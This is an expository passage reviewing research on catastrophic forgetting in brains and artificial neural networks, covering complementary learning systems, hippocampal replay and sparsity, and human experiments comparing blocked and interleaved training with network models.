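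According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, stores knowledge in the same connections it uses to perceive and think. Each experience changes these connections only slightly. The hippocampus quickly stores a compressed record of the event. During recall, rest and sleep, it reactivates the event's pattern in the neocortex, whose connections change a little more each time. Eventually the neocortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus.

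Experiments on animals support this transfer. In two studies, rats whose hippocampus was damaged within a day of an experience later performed at chance, while rats whose hippocampus was damaged after a longer delay did much better. The older memory could not have been stronger if memories only faded in two separate stores. Wilson and McNaughton recorded 50 to 100 cells at once in the hippocampus of rats. Cells that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together during its sleep afterwards, but not during its sleep beforehand. McClelland and colleagues acknowledged that there was little direct evidence that these reactivated patterns reached the neocortex.

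To show why a brain might need two memory stores, they took a network that had learned facts about plants and animals and taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but can't fly. When they trained it on the penguin alone, it learned quickly but began to treat other animals, and to some extent plants, as swimmers that can't fly. When they mixed the penguin facts with the original ones, using the same step size, it learned more slowly but barely lost accuracy on the original facts.

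A simple learning rule shows what small steps contribute. Suppose a connection w tracks the average of some quantity x, such as how strongly two neurons are active together. Each experience changes it by

Δw = ε(x − w)

where ε is the step size. After n more experiences, everything that came before them accounts for (1 − ε)ⁿ of the estimate. With ε = 0.5, ten new experiences reduce that share to 0.1%. With ε = 0.01, they leave it at 90%, but 500 new experiences reduce it to less than 1%. Small steps let the connection average over a long history, but they only postpone the loss if the old kind of experience never returns.

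The neocortex therefore needs a mixture of old and new material. In the theory, everyday life supplies much of the old material, because people who learn about penguins still see robins. The hippocampus mainly supplies the new material, spread over many occasions. Replay in artificial networks usually supplies the old examples instead, while new ones come from outside. The theory is less clear about what protects knowledge in the neocortex that a person neither encounters nor recalls again.

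The theory supports only a limited claim, that a single shared store fails when it learns quickly from one kind of experience at a time. The neocortex is itself a shared store, and in the theory it ends up holding both old and new knowledge. Similarly, in the penguin simulation, the same network with the same step size succeeded or failed depending on the mixture of examples it received. McClelland and colleagues did not show that two stores are the only solution. They noted that researchers could keep looking for ways to reduce interference in a single network without losing too much generalization, but they chose to explain the division that amnesia reveals. Marek and colleagues' networks later worked without a permanent second store, using a temporary copy of themselves for replay.

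The neocortex may fail in the predicted way when practice is narrow enough. McClelland and colleagues report that the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich saw highly repetitive movements make cells in the sensory cortex respond more and more alike. The affected limb lost coordination, a condition called focal dystonia, and therapy that mixed different exercises could correct it in monkeys and people. This is at best a possible parallel, because the account rests on a personal communication and the damage affected the control of a limb rather than memory for facts.

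### Sparse activity in the hippocampus

The hippocampus helps protect the neocortex from catastrophic forgetting, but it faces the same problem because it has to learn one event after another, quickly. It appears to solve this with sparse activity. O'Reilly and Norman, in *Hippocampal and neocortical contributions to memory*, note that far fewer of its cells fire at a time than in the neocortex, which reduces the overlap between memories. Two memories that each activate a random half of the cells share about half of their active cells, compared with about 2% if each activates a random 2%.

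This weakens the brain as a counterexample, because neither part combines full sharing with fast learning. The part that learns fastest seems to avoid interference by sharing less, as French's activation sharpening did in networks, while the part that shares more learns slowly.

Having a hippocampus does not guarantee retention either. The hippocampus supports rats' memory in the experiments on brain damage, yet Ferrara's rats showed no savings when the waiting time changed.

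### Practice in blocks

*Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* (Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues, 2018) gave people and networks the same task, whereas most comparisons use results from different tasks. About 200 people saw pictures of trees and decided whether or not to plant each one in a given garden, north or south. In one garden, leafy trees might grow well and bare ones badly, while in the other only the number of branches mattered. Participants had to work out these rules from the rewards alone.

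Everyone had 200 training trials per garden. One group finished all the trials for one garden before starting the other, and another group had the two gardens in random order. A third group switched gardens every 20 trials, and a fourth switched every two. The final test used new trees, mixed the gardens at random and gave no feedback.

The group that had switched only once did better on this test than the group trained in random order, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.47). It also did better on trials where the garden had just changed, although it had almost no practice at switching. People trained in random order tended to blend the two rules into one, judging trees by both leaves and branches in each garden.

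An image-recognition network behaved in the opposite way. It learned both rules almost perfectly when the gardens came in random order, but when they came in blocks, its accuracy fell to chance after every switch. Each picture showed the garden, so the network had a cue to the task. Flesch and colleagues then gave it a component that had already learned, without any rewards, to describe trees by their leaves and branches. Forgetting decreased but did not disappear. In a separate experiment, people who sorted trees by leaves and branches before training also benefited more from training in blocks.

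Blocked practice does not always help people. When the rules combined leaves and branches in a way that was hard to put into words, blocking no longer improved accuracy, although people still kept the two rules more separate. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reviews other studies and finds the same pattern, in which blocking helps when the task follows a short rule and mixing helps when it doesn't. Instructions can matter too. In *Whether Interleaving or Blocking Is More Effective for Long-Term Learning*, people told to look for a rule did better on new items after blocked practice, while people told to memorize did better after mixed practice. The schedule made no significant difference on the items they had practiced.

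These results show that sequential practice needn't harm people's learning, but they reveal little about how the neocortex handles it. Participants in the tree experiment were tested right after training, so they may have relied on a rule they could state, or on the hippocampus. They also had decades of visual experience, while the network whose performance fell to chance had none. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* offers another explanation, using a model in which a signal for the current task selects which hidden units respond. This signal fades slowly from one trial to the next, so random switching between tasks blurs it, while training in blocks keeps it clear. As a result, the model learns better in blocks and does not forget.

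### Transfer and interference in the same people

People can also resemble networks closely. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, taught 305 people where fictional plants grow on a circular planet in summer and winter. In task A, the angle from summer position to winter position was the same for all six plants, for example 120° clockwise. Task B used six new plants. The angle stayed the same for 103 people, changed by 30° for 101, and changed by 180° for the other 101. After 120 trials on each task, everyone returned to the original plants, this time without feedback on the winter positions. For each person, Holton and colleagues trained a small linear network on the same sequence of trials.

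People and networks both started task B more accurately when its rule was similar to task A's, but the similarity also caused more interference when they returned to task A. Networks whose rule had changed by 30° applied the new rule to the old plants, while those whose rule had changed by 180° went back to the old rule. People showed the same tendency less strongly. Among those who had learned task B, the 30° group was more likely than the 180° group to use the new rule on the old plants (d = 0.53).

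Each plant had its own input unit, so the interference in the networks came from the shared layers above. After a 30° change, the networks represented both tasks along the same directions in the hidden layer, so adjusting the outputs for the new plants also changed the outputs for the old ones. After a 180° change, the networks represented the new task along separate directions, at right angles to the first. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* also finds interference in both brains and networks when tasks are similar but not identical.

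People in the 30° group differed in a way the averages don't show. Of the 80 who had learned task B, 38 used the new rule on the old plants and 42 went back to the old rule. Holton and colleagues call the 38 lumpers and the 42 splitters. They compared lumpers with "rich" networks, which start with small weights and learn features that fit the task, and splitters with "lazy" networks, which start with large weights and change their features little. In the table, an accuracy of 1 means a perfect answer, and random guessing would average 0.5.

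| Measure | Lumpers | Rich networks | Splitters | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy at the start of task B | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy on a plant whose winter position they never saw | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy on summer positions, which follow no rule | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Lumpers were better at applying the rule, and splitters were better at remembering individual plants. Splitters also better remembered which half of the experiment each plant had appeared in (90% correct, compared with 76% for lumpers). Retention therefore came with a disadvantage in people, as it does in networks. Greater effort by one group can't explain the pattern, since each group did better on something.

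However, participants who used the new rule on an old plant may not have forgotten the old rule. They had no sign that the task had changed and got no feedback on winter positions at the end. A lumper could have remembered the old angle and concluded that the rule had changed for every plant. A test of savings or a direct question about the old rule would help to distinguish these possibilities.

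Similar behavior in people and networks doesn't establish a similar mechanism. Holton and colleagues recorded no brain activity, and they point out that the size of a network's starting weights has no direct biological counterpart. They do cite a study in which mice that suffered different amounts of interference also differed in how separate their brain activity was for each task. Networks with replay, elastic weight consolidation or separate modules matched the splitters less well than lazy networks did. But the experiment took about 35 minutes, and the brain's own replay and consolidation may need much longer to have an effect.

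### Too many differences at once

Researchers can give a network sparse activity, replay or a new learning rule while leaving everything else unchanged. A brain differs from a standard network in all three ways at once. It also has specialized regions, and its synapses may store changes on several timescales, as in Benna and Fusi's model. Comparing people with a standard network therefore can't identify why people forget gradually, even if there is one main reason.

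Damage to the hippocampus comes closest to removing a single feature from the brain. Patients keep much of their older knowledge, and with enough repetition they can still learn skills and some facts. This fits the idea of a slow store that learns without destroying existing knowledge. But these patients learn too little new material to show what would happen if the neocortex had to learn quickly on its own.
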